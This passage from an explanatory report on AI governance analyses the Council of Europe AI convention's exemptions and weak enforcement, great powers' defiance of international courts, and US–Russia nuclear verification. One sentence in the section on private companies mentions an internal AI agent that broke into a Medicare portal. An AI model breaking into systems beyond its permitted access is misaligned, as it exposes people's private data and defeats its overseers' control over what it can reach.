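Most of the articles, however, only require a party to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a government can comply by keeping the laws it already has. The Council of Europe (2024) adds in its explanatory report on the convention that administrative measures and non-binding guidance can be enough, and that the drafters did not intend to create any new human rights. Article 16 also requires each party to assess the need for a moratorium or ban, but only for uses of AI that the party itself considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government that considers its facial recognition cameras compatible with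 all three therefore does not have to assess whether to ban them.

### The choice over private companies

Article 3(1)(a) applies the whole convention to public authorities and to private firms acting on their behalf, such as a contractor that runs software for the police. For all other private activity, Article 3(1)(b) lets each party either apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies or take "other appropriate measures" to address the risks. Each party must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and it can change its declaration at any time.

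By October 2026, three signatories had filed declarations, according to the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl. Norway and the EU chose to apply the obligations to companies, while Ukraine chose other measures. The United States had not filed a declaration and does not have to until it ratifies.

The second option demands little. The explanatory report treats the duty to address risks from private actors as binding but allows states to meet it with voluntary measures. The United States could therefore ratify, point to existing consumer law and AI companies' own safety commitments, and plausibly claim to comply. The drafters wrote that they expected such approaches to develop over time. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) objects that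 the resulting uncertainty could jeopardise the convention's aim, given how much AI development is done by private companies.

Article 3(3) also exempts research and development on systems not yet made available for use. The exemption does not cover testing that could interfere with human rights. An internal agent like the one that broke into the Medicare portal might or might not be exempt, depending on whether its task counted as research and whether anyone's privacy was at risk.

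### National security and defence

Two other exemptions matter more for the great powers. Under Article 3(2), a party need not apply the convention to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", whether companies or state agencies carry them out. The understanding is that these activities still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect the party's democratic institutions. Article 3(4) excludes national defence altogether, so military AI is outside the convention.

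The drafters took the wording of the defence exclusion from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which has kept national defence out of the organisation's work since 1949.

The other exemptions came out of two years of bargaining. Russia took no part after its expulsion. The eleven outside states that joined the talks as observers included the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan, but not China. The negotiating committee also admitted 68 representatives of civil society and industry, but the news site Euractiv reported in January 2023 that the United States had secured their exclusion from the drafting group. A year later, it reported that the United States was leading a push to limit the treaty to public bodies and that the European Commission was resisting. The compromise was the choice in Article 3(1)(b), which kept companies within the treaty but did not require any government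 to regulate them in the European way.

It is less clear who pushed hardest for the national security exemption, because the drafting took place in private. The United States was probably not alone in pushing for it. The EU had written a similar exclusion into its AI Act, and European governments guard their control over intelligence agencies as closely as the United States does.

Critics attacked both results. Civil society groups had asked the negotiators to treat companies like public bodies and to drop any blanket exemption for national security. The European Data Protection Supervisor, an EU privacy watchdog that was part of the EU's delegation, warned in March 2024 that the draft was too general and largely declaratory. Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, who observed the talks, told Reuters that governments had watered down the text and that its caveats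 put its enforceability in doubt. SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* was milder, describing the exemptions as the usual concession needed to satisfy many nations.

Defenders put more weight on who might join. Marija Pejčinović Burić, then the Council's secretary general, called the convention an "open treaty with a potentially global reach", in remarks reported by Leblanc in *European Union among first signatories of Council of Europe’s Framework Convention*. The Council's parliamentary assembly, PACE, had wanted a treaty addressed to everyone involved in AI, with mechanisms to ensure its implementation, yet it "warmly" welcomed the final draft. Defenders can also point out that the security exemption leaves the older human rights treaties in place. Those treaties help someone with a complaint against a European government more than they help someone under American surveillance, who has no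 international court to turn to.

The concessions led the United States to sign the convention, but two years later it had not ratified it. So far, the Europeans have accepted weaker terms without binding the country they were trying to accommodate.

### Border screening and an intelligence search

A single system with two uses best illustrates the effect of the exemptions. Suppose the United States ratified the convention, and Customs and Border Protection, the federal agency that inspects arrivals, used AI to score foreign travellers for risk. An airport officer sees a traveller's high score and refuses them entry.

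The agency is a public authority, so Article 3(1)(a) applies to it and would also apply to a contractor running the software. The explanatory report lists border control among the uses governments should consider when assessing risks. Before introducing the system, the government would have to examine, for example, whether it flags some ethnic groups without good reason, and then keep monitoring the results. It would also need safeguards for travellers' data. If the score "substantially informed" the refusal, the traveller should receive enough information to contest it and have somewhere to complain. The report also recommends that a person with the necessary training and authority review such decisions.

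The United States would have considerable room to narrow these duties. It could decide for itself what "substantially informed" means, and it could withhold information on security grounds. It would owe remedies only to the extent that its existing international obligations require them. Because it reads the Covenant as protecting only people on its territory, the traveller at the airport would have a better claim than a visa applicant abroad whom the same software rejected.

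If an American intelligence agency runs the software over the same travel records to look for a foreign government's spies, Article 3(2) releases the United States from every duty just described. The search must still meet the Covenant's requirements, but the new convention gives the traveller no additional protection. If the armed forces ran the search for national defence, Article 3(4) would exclude the search from the convention even if the US government wanted to apply it.

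Using a system for an intelligence search does not exempt its use for border screening. Under the explanatory report, the convention still covers a dual-use system when a government uses it for purposes other than national security, and it covers ordinary law enforcement as long as national security is not at stake. But a government can argue that it is. President Trump declared a national emergency at the southern border on his first day back in office in January 2025. An administration that regards immigration as a security threat could claim the exemption for the airport screening too, and the convention provides no judge to reject the claim.

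### Oversight without a court

The convention relies on a Conference of the Parties, a meeting of the governments that have joined. It can discuss problems, recommend interpretations, propose amendments and help to settle disputes. Each party must report to the conference within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on how it applies the convention to public bodies and companies. Parties in a dispute must try to settle it by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. Individuals cannot complain to the conference, which has no inspectors and no power to impose penalties.

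A breach is therefore most likely to be detected from within the country concerned. Article 26 requires every party to have an independent and impartial oversight body with enough powers, expertise and money to do its job. This could be the convention's most useful provision in a state with a free press and working courts. Its weakness is that the government appoints and funds the body that oversees it. If a president disabled that body by removing its members, as happened to the American privacy oversight board, the conference could only criticise.

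The convention's lack of a court matters less for European states, because people can still take an AI case to the European Court of Human Rights, as Glukhin did. The United States would face only the conference. It could also leave on about three months' notice without giving a reason, which is easier than leaving most arms control treaties. The conference can restrict the role of a party that the Council of Europe has expelled for serious human rights violations, and the Council's governments can bring similar restrictions on a non-member by cutting off relations with it. Losing a seat at the conference would matter little to a government that already boycotts UN reviews of its record.

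### Signatures and ratifications

Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026. Fifteen signatories are Council of Europe member states, and the others are the EU, the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and Uruguay. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026. The Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) lists a second ratification, by Bosnia and Herzegovina on 28 October. The Council of Europe had recorded no others by 26 November.

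Three of the five required ratifications must come from member states of the Council. Bosnia and Herzegovina counts towards those three but the EU does not, so the convention needs at least three more ratifications, including two from member states. It will then enter into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. If the last required ratification arrived in December 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

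Several websites wrongly state that the convention entered into force on 1 November 2025. An update to Werner's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (2024) lists Britain, France and Norway among the countries that had ratified it. None of the three has ratified it, and France has not signed it in its own name.

Some signatories are slow to ratify. The Swiss government decided in February 2025 to ratify, but it does not plan to consult on the necessary legislation until spring 2027, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a page from OFCOM, its communications office. In the United States, a president would normally need the support of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify. The Trump administration has rejected international control of AI and is unlikely to seek that support. Until the United States ratifies, it has only a signatory's weak interim duty.

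Russia and China cannot currently join the convention. Only Council of Europe members, the EU and the states that took part in the negotiations may sign. After the convention enters into force, the Council can invite other states, but every existing party must agree. Ratifying would therefore let Ukraine keep Russia out, and it would let the United States keep China out.

### The EU's declaration and the delayed AI Act

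In its declaration, the EU undertook to use the AI Act, its 2024 law on artificial intelligence, to apply the convention's obligations to private actors that sell, supply or use AI systems in the EU. Under the proposed decision on ratification, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)265* (2025), the EU would implement the convention "exclusively" through the AI Act and other relevant EU law.

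The EU's undertaking therefore covers American and Chinese companies that sell AI in Europe, even though their own governments are not parties to the convention. The convention adds little pressure, because the AI Act would apply to those companies anyway, with fines of up to 7 per cent of worldwide turnover for the most serious breaches. As with data transfers, the EU's leverage comes from access to the European market.

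The declaration also makes the convention's effect on companies depend on a law that the EU can change by itself, and the EU soon changed it. The act's most detailed duties concern "high-risk" systems, including those used in hiring, credit, policing and border control. They require risk management, good data, record-keeping and human oversight, much the same as the convention requires in general terms. Most were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July, ten weeks after the EU ratified the convention. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published in The National Law Review that month, the amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

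The delay does not breach the convention, which is not in force. But if the convention took effect in April 2027, the EU would be bound by all its obligations to the other parties eight months before the first of the high-risk duties applied. Until then, it would have to rely on the parts of the AI Act already in effect, such as the ban on certain practices, and on older laws against discrimination and misuse of data. A bank customer refused a loan by a fully automated system could still demand human review under EU data protection law, but the system's supplier would not yet have to test and document it as the AI Act requires. The EU could argue that the convention lets each party choose its measures and adjust them to the risk. The other parties would have no vote on a further postponement, though they could ask about it when the EU's first report fell due, up to two years after the convention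 took effect.

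## Court rulings against great powers and the Security Council veto

The Council of Europe's AI convention has no court. A future treaty could have one, but the great powers have mostly refused to obey past rulings against them that touched their security or territorial claims. They have sometimes complied when a ruling concerned money or trade, particularly if the winner could retaliate.

### How a state comes before a court

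States can consent to the ICJ's jurisdiction in three ways. They can agree to submit a particular dispute, or they can join a treaty with a clause that sends disputes about it to the Court. A state can also file a general declaration accepting in advance cases from any other state with a similar declaration. Among the Security Council's five permanent members, which include the three great powers, only Britain still has such a declaration in force. A case against a great power therefore usually depends on a treaty clause, and the great powers often opt out of such clauses when they join a treaty.

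An arbitral tribunal is a panel that hears a single dispute. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea makes arbitration compulsory for many disputes between its parties, which include China and Russia but not the United States. A state cannot stop a case by refusing to take part, because a neutral official appoints any arbitrators it fails to appoint.

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries individuals. It has jurisdiction over genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes if the suspect is a national of one of its 125 member states or the crime took place on a member's territory, as van den Berg (2026) explains in *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions*. None of the three great powers is a member, but their soldiers and leaders can still face charges for what they do in a member state. The Security Council can also refer other situations to the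 ICC, but Russia and China vetoed a referral of Syria in 2014.

### Why the veto blocks enforcement

Under Article 94 of the UN Charter, every member undertakes to comply with ICJ decisions in cases to which it is a party. If the losing state does not comply, the winning state can ask the Security Council to act. A resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and fails if any permanent member votes against it. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on enforcement, so a permanent member can veto enforcement of a judgment against itself. The Council has never ordered measures under Article 94.

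The General Assembly, where every UN member can vote and no state has a veto, can condemn a state but cannot force it to comply. Since 2022 it has met within ten working days of each Security Council veto to debate it. The debate exposes the permanent member that cast the veto to criticism, but the veto stands.

### Nicaragua v. United States

Nicaragua sued the United States in April 1984 for arming the contras and mining Nicaraguan harbours. Three days earlier, the United States had announced that it no longer accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction over Central American disputes, although its declaration accepting the court's jurisdiction required six months' notice of any change. The judges ruled that the notice period applied, and the United States then stopped taking part in the case.

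On 27 June 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had unlawfully used force against Nicaragua and intervened in its affairs, and that the United States must stop and pay compensation. An American reservation kept the judges from applying the UN Charter directly, so they relied on customary international law, which contains much the same prohibitions.

The United States, which had already withdrawn its general declaration, rejected the judgment. Congress approved $100 million for the contras that year. The United States vetoed two Security Council resolutions on the case, in July and October, and the General Assembly then called for compliance by 94 votes to 3. Nicaragua never received compensation. A new government, which needed American aid, dropped the claim in 1991.

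Congress did more than the Court to restrain the policy. The Senate condemned the mining by 84 votes to 12 the day after Nicaragua filed its case, and Congress ended military aid to the contras in 1988, after the Iran–contra scandal. The lawsuit may have strengthened the opponents' arguments, but many of them had objected before Nicaragua filed it.

### The South China Sea award

The Philippines began arbitration against China in January 2013. China claims most of the South China Sea within a boundary known as the nine-dash line. It refused to take part, arguing that the dispute was really about sovereignty over islands, which the Law of the Sea convention does not govern, and about sea boundaries, which China had excluded from arbitration in 2006.

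The tribunal decided it could rule on most of the claims without settling either question. On 12 July 2016 it held that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources within the line, had violated Philippine rights, and had badly damaged coral reefs by building artificial islands. Satellite images made the construction easy to prove.

China declared the award null and void. That October it let Filipino fishermen return to Scarborough Shoal, where the tribunal had found that China had unlawfully kept them out. But by then a new Philippine president, Rodrigo Duterte, had set the award aside and visited Beijing in search of investment, so this looks more like a political bargain than compliance. China kept its artificial islands and armed them. After Duterte's successor began to invoke the award again, Chinese coast guard ships used water cannon against Philippine vessels.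 The award has helped the Philippines win diplomatic support but not regain control of the waters.

### The order to Russia and the warrant for Putin

Ukraine went to the ICJ two days after Russia's full-scale invasion began in February 2022. Both countries belong to the Genocide Convention, which sends disputes about it to the Court. Russia had accused Ukraine of genocide in the Donbas to help justify the invasion, and Ukraine argued that this accusation created such a dispute. On 16 March, 18 days after Ukraine filed, the judges voted 13 to 2 for a binding interim order that Russia suspend its military operations while the case continued. The Russian and Chinese judges dissented.

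Russia rejected the order and continued the war. It had already vetoed a Security Council resolution demanding that it withdraw. In February 2024 the Court decided that the Genocide Convention did not give it jurisdiction over the lawfulness of the invasion after all, and kept only Ukraine's request for a declaration that Ukraine had not committed genocide. A treaty clause that gives a court jurisdiction covers only disputes about that treaty, even if the larger dispute is about a war.

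The ICC issued a warrant for President Vladimir Putin on 17 March 2023 over the unlawful deportation of Ukrainian children. Russia is not a member, but Ukraine had accepted the court's jurisdiction over crimes on its territory. Member states must arrest a suspect who enters their territory, and Putin stayed away from an August 2023 summit in South Africa, which is a member. He visited Mongolia, also a member, in September 2024 and was not arrested. The ICC's judges found Mongolia had breached its duty but could only refer the matter to the other members.

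Russia retaliated in December 2025, when a Moscow court sentenced the ICC's prosecutor and eight of its judges to prison in their absence. The warrant has somewhat limited Putin's travel and damaged Russia's prestige, but it has not changed the course of the war.

### When powerful states partly complied

In September 2013 Russian forces seized the *Arctic Sunrise*, a Dutch-registered Greenpeace ship, and detained the 30 people aboard after a protest at an oil platform. Russia refused to take part in the case the Netherlands brought under the Law of the Sea convention. It freed the crew under a domestic amnesty and released the ship in 2014. A tribunal later awarded the Netherlands about €5.4 million plus interest, and in 2019 Russia paid €2.7 million to settle. Paying was cheap and did not require Russia to give up territory or end a military operation.

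Britain split the Chagos Islands from Mauritius in 1965, before Mauritian independence, and removed up to 2,000 people so that the United States could build a base on the largest island, Diego Garcia. In 2019 the International Court of Justice advised that Britain must end its administration of the islands as rapidly as possible. The opinion was not binding, and Britain at first dismissed it. But Britain opened talks with Mauritius in 2022, and in May 2025 it signed a treaty to hand over sovereignty and lease Diego Garcia back for at least £120 million a year.

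The transfer has not happened. ABC News' *What to know about the deal by Britain* (2026) reports that the Trump administration first welcomed the treaty, but President Trump called it "an act of GREAT STUPIDITY" in January 2026, and the ratification bill ran out of time in May. According to the Institute for Security Studies' *Has Mauritius Lost Its Agency in the Chagos Deal?* (2026), the United States withdrew its support amid disputes over Greenland and Britain's refusal to let it use the island for offensive operations against Iran. Britain's defence secretary said in September that the deal could not proceed without American backing.

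allAfrica's *Navin Ramgoolam et Andy Burnham visent une feuille de route d'ici décembre* (2026) reports that Mauritius announced on 5 November that the two prime ministers had agreed to draw up a joint plan, with a first deadline in December. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, has said he wants to "recast the arrangement", according to Anadolu's *British premier seeks to ‘recast’ UK-Mauritius deal over Chagos Islands* (2026), but has not made clear what he would change. Britain has changed its position considerably since 2019, partly because it feared that a later binding ruling could threaten the base, but an ally that was never a party to the case has been able to delay the result.

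Trade rulings had the best record of compliance. If the losing government did not comply, the World Trade Organization (WTO) let the winner impose tariffs on it, up to the value of the harm. In December 2003 President George W. Bush lifted tariffs on steel after the WTO's appeals body ruled against them and the EU prepared duties on more than $2 billion of American goods. China ended its export quotas on rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, in 2015 after losing to the United States, the EU and Japan. The United States did not fully comply in a dispute with Brazil over cotton subsidies. It kept some of the subsidies and paid Brazil $300 million in 2014 to settle.

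The United States complained that the World Trade Organization's appeals judges were exceeding their powers, and it blocked new appointments. By December 2019, too few judges remained to hear appeals. The appeals body now has no judges, so a government that loses a case can stop the ruling from taking effect by appealing. The United States did this in January 2023, after a panel ruled against its 2018 tariffs on steel and aluminium.

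### The American campaign against the criminal court

The United States, which ignored an international court in 1986, has been trying since February 2025 to disable the International Criminal Court (ICC). Executive Order 14203 lets the government sanction foreigners who help the ICC pursue Americans or nationals of certain allies without their governments' consent. The presidency of the Assembly of States Parties (2025), which represents the ICC's members, protested in June 2025 after the number of sanctioned officials reached five. In December, Secretary of State Marco Rubio sanctioned two more judges. In *Sanctioning ICC Judges Directly Engaged in the Illegitimate Targeting of Israel* (2025), he gave as one reason that they had voted with the majority against an Israeli appeal.

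The U.S. State Department's *Advancing the United States’ Campaign to Address the Threat* (2026) announced sanctions on 18 August against the court's president, Tomoko Akane of Japan. Akane was one of the judges who issued the warrant for Putin, and only Russia had sanctioned her before (Shelton, 2026, *US imposes new sanctions on ICC president, senior lawyer*). The sanctions freeze any American assets she has and in effect cut her off from the US financial system, to which nearly all international banks are closely tied.

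On 9 October the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court as a whole. American companies have six months to end their dealings with the court, which will lose access to dollars, financial services and American technology companies (Quell 2026, *‘Piece by piece’: Trump administration vows to dismantle International Criminal Court*). Rubio threatened to "end the ICC" if it did not back down (Lee 2026, *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions*).

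The United States never joined the ICC and argues that a treaty between other states cannot subject Americans to the court without American consent. The usual reply is that a country may try foreigners for crimes on its own soil and may delegate that power to an international court. Defenders of the American position answer that prosecuting another state's soldiers and leaders for official acts is different from prosecuting a tourist for theft. The United States has not applied its argument consistently. President Biden called the court's warrant for Putin "justified", although Russia had not joined the court either.

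The ICC's members have stayed united so far. On 7 December they unanimously agreed to create a contact group of up to 11 states to seek relief from the sanctions, according to *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions* (van den Berg, 2026). They did not adopt American demands to limit the court's power to investigate political and military leaders, but several diplomats had said privately that its jurisdiction over sitting leaders of non-member states could be "clarified". A concession on that point could also help Putin. Three ICC judges have sued the US government over the sanctions against them, and the case was still pending in October, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*.

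### Withdrawals and uses of force

The United States has also left many international institutions. On his first day in office in January 2025, President Trump ordered withdrawal from the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement. In a memorandum of 7 January 2026, he ordered departments to withdraw from 66 more organisations and treaties, including the UN's main climate convention and the International Law Commission, which wrote the articles on state responsibility. Russia began leaving the European convention against torture in 2025. Both countries have also left arms control treaties. China has stayed in most of the institutions it has joined, and in May 2025 it founded an international organisation in Hong Kong that mediates disputes between states without issuing binding rulings.

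Russia and the United States have both used force without the Security Council's authority, usually offering a legal reason. Russia told the Council in February 2022 that its invasion of Ukraine was self-defence under Article 51 of the Charter. The United States justified its strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as collective self-defence of Israel. From that September it attacked boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific, killing more than 100 people by the end of the year, on the theory that it was in an armed conflict with drug cartels. In January 2026 American forces struck Caracas and seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in an operation the American ambassador described to the Council as law enforcement. The following month the United States and Israel began a much larger war against Iran, which Trump justified as a response to imminent threats.

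Many international lawyers rejected these justifications. A country can defend itself against an armed attack, but drug smuggling does not usually count as one, and an indictment in New York does not authorise bombing a foreign capital. China has not fought a war in this period, although its coast guard has used force at sea.

### Has the order collapsed?

Amnesty International (2026) called the campaign against the ICC the latest in a series of "existential assaults" on international justice and the rules-based order. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that the world was living through a rupture and the old order would not return.

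Such announcements are not new. The lawyer Thomas Franck asked in a 1970 article who had killed Article 2(4), the Charter's ban on force, and Louis Henkin replied the next year that reports of its death were exaggerated. The record of the 1980s supports Henkin's caution. The Soviet Union was occupying Afghanistan when the United States defied the ICJ over Nicaragua. In December 1989 the United States invaded Panama and seized its ruler, Manuel Noriega, to try him on drug charges, much as it later did with Maduro. The United States, Britain and France vetoed a Security Council resolution condemning the invasion. It is hard to find an earlier time when great powers obeyed courts on matters of war, and so hard to show that their compliance has declined.

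Defiance alone is therefore poor evidence of decline. According to the *Nicaragua* judgment, a state that breaks a rule but defends its conduct by appealing to exceptions within the rule confirms the rule. A better sign of decline, then, would be governments no longer offering a legal defence. On that measure the evidence is mixed. American officials still send letters citing self-defence, but Trump told *The New York Times* in January 2026 that he did not need international law and that only his own morality could stop him.

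The reaction of other states also matters, because a rule weakens when nobody objects to a breach. In March 2022, 141 states voted in the General Assembly to demand Russia's withdrawal from Ukraine. A resolution in February 2025 again calling for withdrawal won only 93 votes, and the United States voted against it alongside Russia. The texts differed, and some governments abstained to leave room for peace talks, but the American change of side still reduced support for the rule. Britain's refusal to let Diego Garcia be used for the first attacks on Iran, which annoyed its closest ally, is evidence of continued support. Britain later allowed only "specific and limited defensive operations", a distinction that follows the law of self-defence.

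It would also be a bad sign if smaller states stopped using courts or obeying them. Nigeria handed the Bakassi peninsula to Cameroon after losing at the ICJ in 2002, although the area was thought to be rich in oil. Governments still bring cases to the Court, which has recently had about two dozen pending, compared with a handful in 1986.

The attack on the ICC is the strongest evidence that international courts have become weaker. When a state ignores a judgment, the court can still hear other cases, including those between other states. Sanctions on banks and software suppliers could stop the ICC from hearing any case at all. The blocking of the WTO's appeals judges, which began before 2025, had a similar effect. Together, this evidence suggests that great powers were never reliably bound on questions of force, while the courts and trade bodies that used to work for everyone else have become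 weaker.

### What a court could do for an AI treaty

A court could not by itself make a great power give up an AI system that its leaders considered vital. But it could settle whether a breach had occurred, which would help other governments coordinate a response. Its usefulness would depend on how negotiators dealt with several weaknesses in the older cases.

An AI treaty would have to secure states' consent to a court's jurisdiction in advance and make that consent hard to withdraw. The United States has repeatedly left a court's jurisdiction after an unfavourable case. In 2005 it quit a protocol on consular disputes after losing to Mexico over prisoners on death row, and in 2018 it announced its exit from a 1955 treaty with Iran on the day the ICJ ordered it to ease some sanctions. An AI treaty could forbid reservations to its court clause and preserve the court's jurisdiction over anything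 a state did before it left. The European Court of Human Rights had this kind of jurisdiction in Glukhin, which it decided after Russia had left the European Convention on Human Rights. A great power might refuse to join an AI treaty on those terms.

Courts may also rule too slowly. The *Nicaragua* judgment took 26 months and the South China Sea award 42, long enough for a company to train several generations of models. The ICJ's order to Russia shows that judges can act within weeks, but the invasion was public. Judges would have little evidence of a secret training run unless the treaty also provided inspectors or other monitoring. The treaty could let judges draw an adverse inference if a government refused access.

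The WTO is a better model for penalties than the Security Council, where the offender could veto any action. Judges could rule on the breach and authorise the injured states to respond, for instance by restricting exports of advanced chips or access to their markets. Like other countermeasures, this would work best between the United States and China. It would fail if the treaty let each state decide for itself when national security excused a breach, because almost any dispute over advanced AI would fall under that exception.

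A new court would also need banks, cloud storage and software that no single party could cut off. In late 2025 the ICC decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source product. A tribunal that ruled on American AI companies while relying on their servers would be even more vulnerable to being cut off.

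## Nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow

The United States and the Soviet Union enforced their nuclear treaties by watching each other's weapons and threatening to build more if the other cheated, rather than by giving a court power over the treaties. For about three decades, this worked well enough that the two rivals destroyed thousands of missiles and let each other's officers inspect their bases. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 and New START, signed in 2010, are therefore the strongest precedents for a binding agreement between great powers on AI, although both have ended.

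### The INF Treaty

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty on 8 December 1987, and it took effect the following June. It banned all land-based nuclear and conventional missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, but not missiles launched from ships or aircraft, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. A total ban is easier to monitor than a ceiling because finding one banned missile proves a breach.

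Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union first exchanged lists of their missiles, launchers and bases. Inspectors then visited the listed sites to check the numbers, 30 to 90 days after the treaty took effect. Most of the missiles were blown apart or cut in half, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*, while inspectors from the other side watched. By May 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles (Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*), 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American.

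Each side could also inspect designated sites at short notice. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, puts the quota at 20 inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, a total of 185 over 13 years. Up to 30 inspectors also lived outside the gates of a former missile plant in each country, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah, and checked what came out (Federation of American Scientists).

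Each side also used satellites to check the other's compliance. The Jerusalem Post's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* explains that neither side could interfere with the other's satellites, and that there were arrangements to open the roofs of shelters for mobile strategic missiles so that satellites could see inside. Disputes went to a Special Verification Commission, where officials from both sides could discuss a complaint but nobody could rule on it.

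Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended on schedule in 2001, so the United States had to rely on secret intelligence when it accused Russia in July 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. The treaty let a party test a ship's missile from a fixed launcher on land. In 2018 Dan Coats, then the American director of national intelligence, said Russia had fired the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher and then less than 500 from a mobile one, so that neither kind of test looked unlawful by itself.

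Russia replied that the missile's range was only 480 kilometres, and that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. The commission met in 2016 and 2017 without settling either complaint. In February 2019 the United States gave the required six months' notice, and left the treaty on 2 August. Its second motive was China, which had never joined. The American commander in the Pacific had told Congress in 2017 that more than 90 per cent of China's land-based missiles would violate the treaty if China were a member.

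Russia said it would not deploy such missiles in any region before the United States did. This was only a political commitment, and Russia dropped it in August 2025.

### New START

New START took effect on 5 February 2011 and set ceilings that both sides had to meet within seven years:

- 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, with each heavy bomber counting as one whatever it could carry
- 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers
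- 800 launchers and heavy bombers in total, deployed or not.

The treaty did not limit warheads in storage or short-range nuclear weapons, of which Russia has many more than the United States.

Twice a year, each government gave the other figures for its forces, broken down by base. It also notified the other whenever a missile moved, left a factory or went out of service, and by early 2023 the two had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications. Each missile and bomber had its own identification number, so inspectors could check what they found against the other side's declarations.

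Under New START, each side could make 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at other sites. At a missile base, the hosts first declared how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors picked one missile, and the hosts opened its nose and showed them the warheads under covers. The inspectors could count the warheads but learned little about their design. A Bilateral Consultative Commission met in private to deal with practical disputes.

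Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. The two sides had carried out 328 by then. In February 2021 the two presidents extended the treaty for five years, the only extension it allowed. Russia refused to readmit inspectors in August 2022, and on 21 February 2023 Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty but would stay within its ceilings. The treaty contained a withdrawal clause but no right to suspend, and the United States called the suspension legally invalid. It responded with what it described as lawful countermeasures, withholding its own data and notifications and revoking Russian inspectors' visas. In early 2025 the State Department reported that Russia might have exceeded the warhead ceiling by a small number for parts of 2024.

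### After the ceilings lapsed

New START expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Putin had offered to keep to its ceilings for another year if the United States did the same. Trump instead wanted "a new, improved and modernized" deal that included China, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). In February 2026, Sergei Lavrov told the Russian parliament that Russia would stay within the old ceilings as long as the United States did. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported "handshake deal" to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked.

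The two sides did not negotiate during those six months. In August a source told Kommersant that there was no dialogue on the subject (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026), and in September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). Any restraint since February has therefore been voluntary, and without inspections or data exchanges neither side can prove its restraint to the other.

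China has never accepted a limit on its nuclear arsenal. It has more than 600 warheads, according to AP, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000, so Chinese leaders see little to gain from a ceiling now. American and Chinese officials last met to discuss nuclear arms control in November 2023, and China declined to continue the talks because of American arms transfers to Taiwan.

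On 19 November 2026 Xi Jinping hosted Trump and Putin in Shenzhen. The three presidents promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Trump said that morning that China had offered to stop building weapons if the United States gave up 2,000. Xi's published remarks left out China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts before it will negotiate. China may be slightly more willing to negotiate, or Xi may just have been polite as host. Putin said that the joint statement would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

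### Coe and Vaynman's model

Arms races are expensive, and rivals could often reach the same balance of power more cheaply by agreement, but they seldom do. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes this to a transparency–security trade-off: inspectors thorough enough to prove a state's compliance may also learn things that would help their own side in a war. Fear of cheating alone is not a sufficient explanation, because a state can prove its compliance by letting inspectors in.

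In the model, State A wants to stop State B from building a new weapon. In each period, A either makes B an offer or takes a step that also hurts A itself, such as attacking B or starting an arms race. B decides whether to allow monitoring, whether to accept the offer, and whether to arm in secret. If B stays closed, A can watch it only with spies and satellites. If B opens up, A is more likely to catch cheating, but what A sees may also help it in a conflict. If there is no deal, B stays closed and arms, and A either tolerates this or responds.

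The reciprocity model in the first section took the chance of catching a cheat as given. Here B can raise it, at a price. Call this chance *q*. Let *s* be the chance that secret work produces the weapon in any one period, *k* the cost of that work, *G* what the weapon would gain B compared with being caught and punished, and *S* the value that the deal saves by avoiding arming and conflict. With *d* as the discount factor again, B can be trusted not to cheat secretly if:

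*d*[*s* + *q*(1 − *s*)]*S* ≥ *dsG* − *k*

The left side is the most that B can expect to lose by cheating. The deal ends if the work succeeds, because A then sees the weapon, or if the work fails but A detects it. The right side is B's expected gain.

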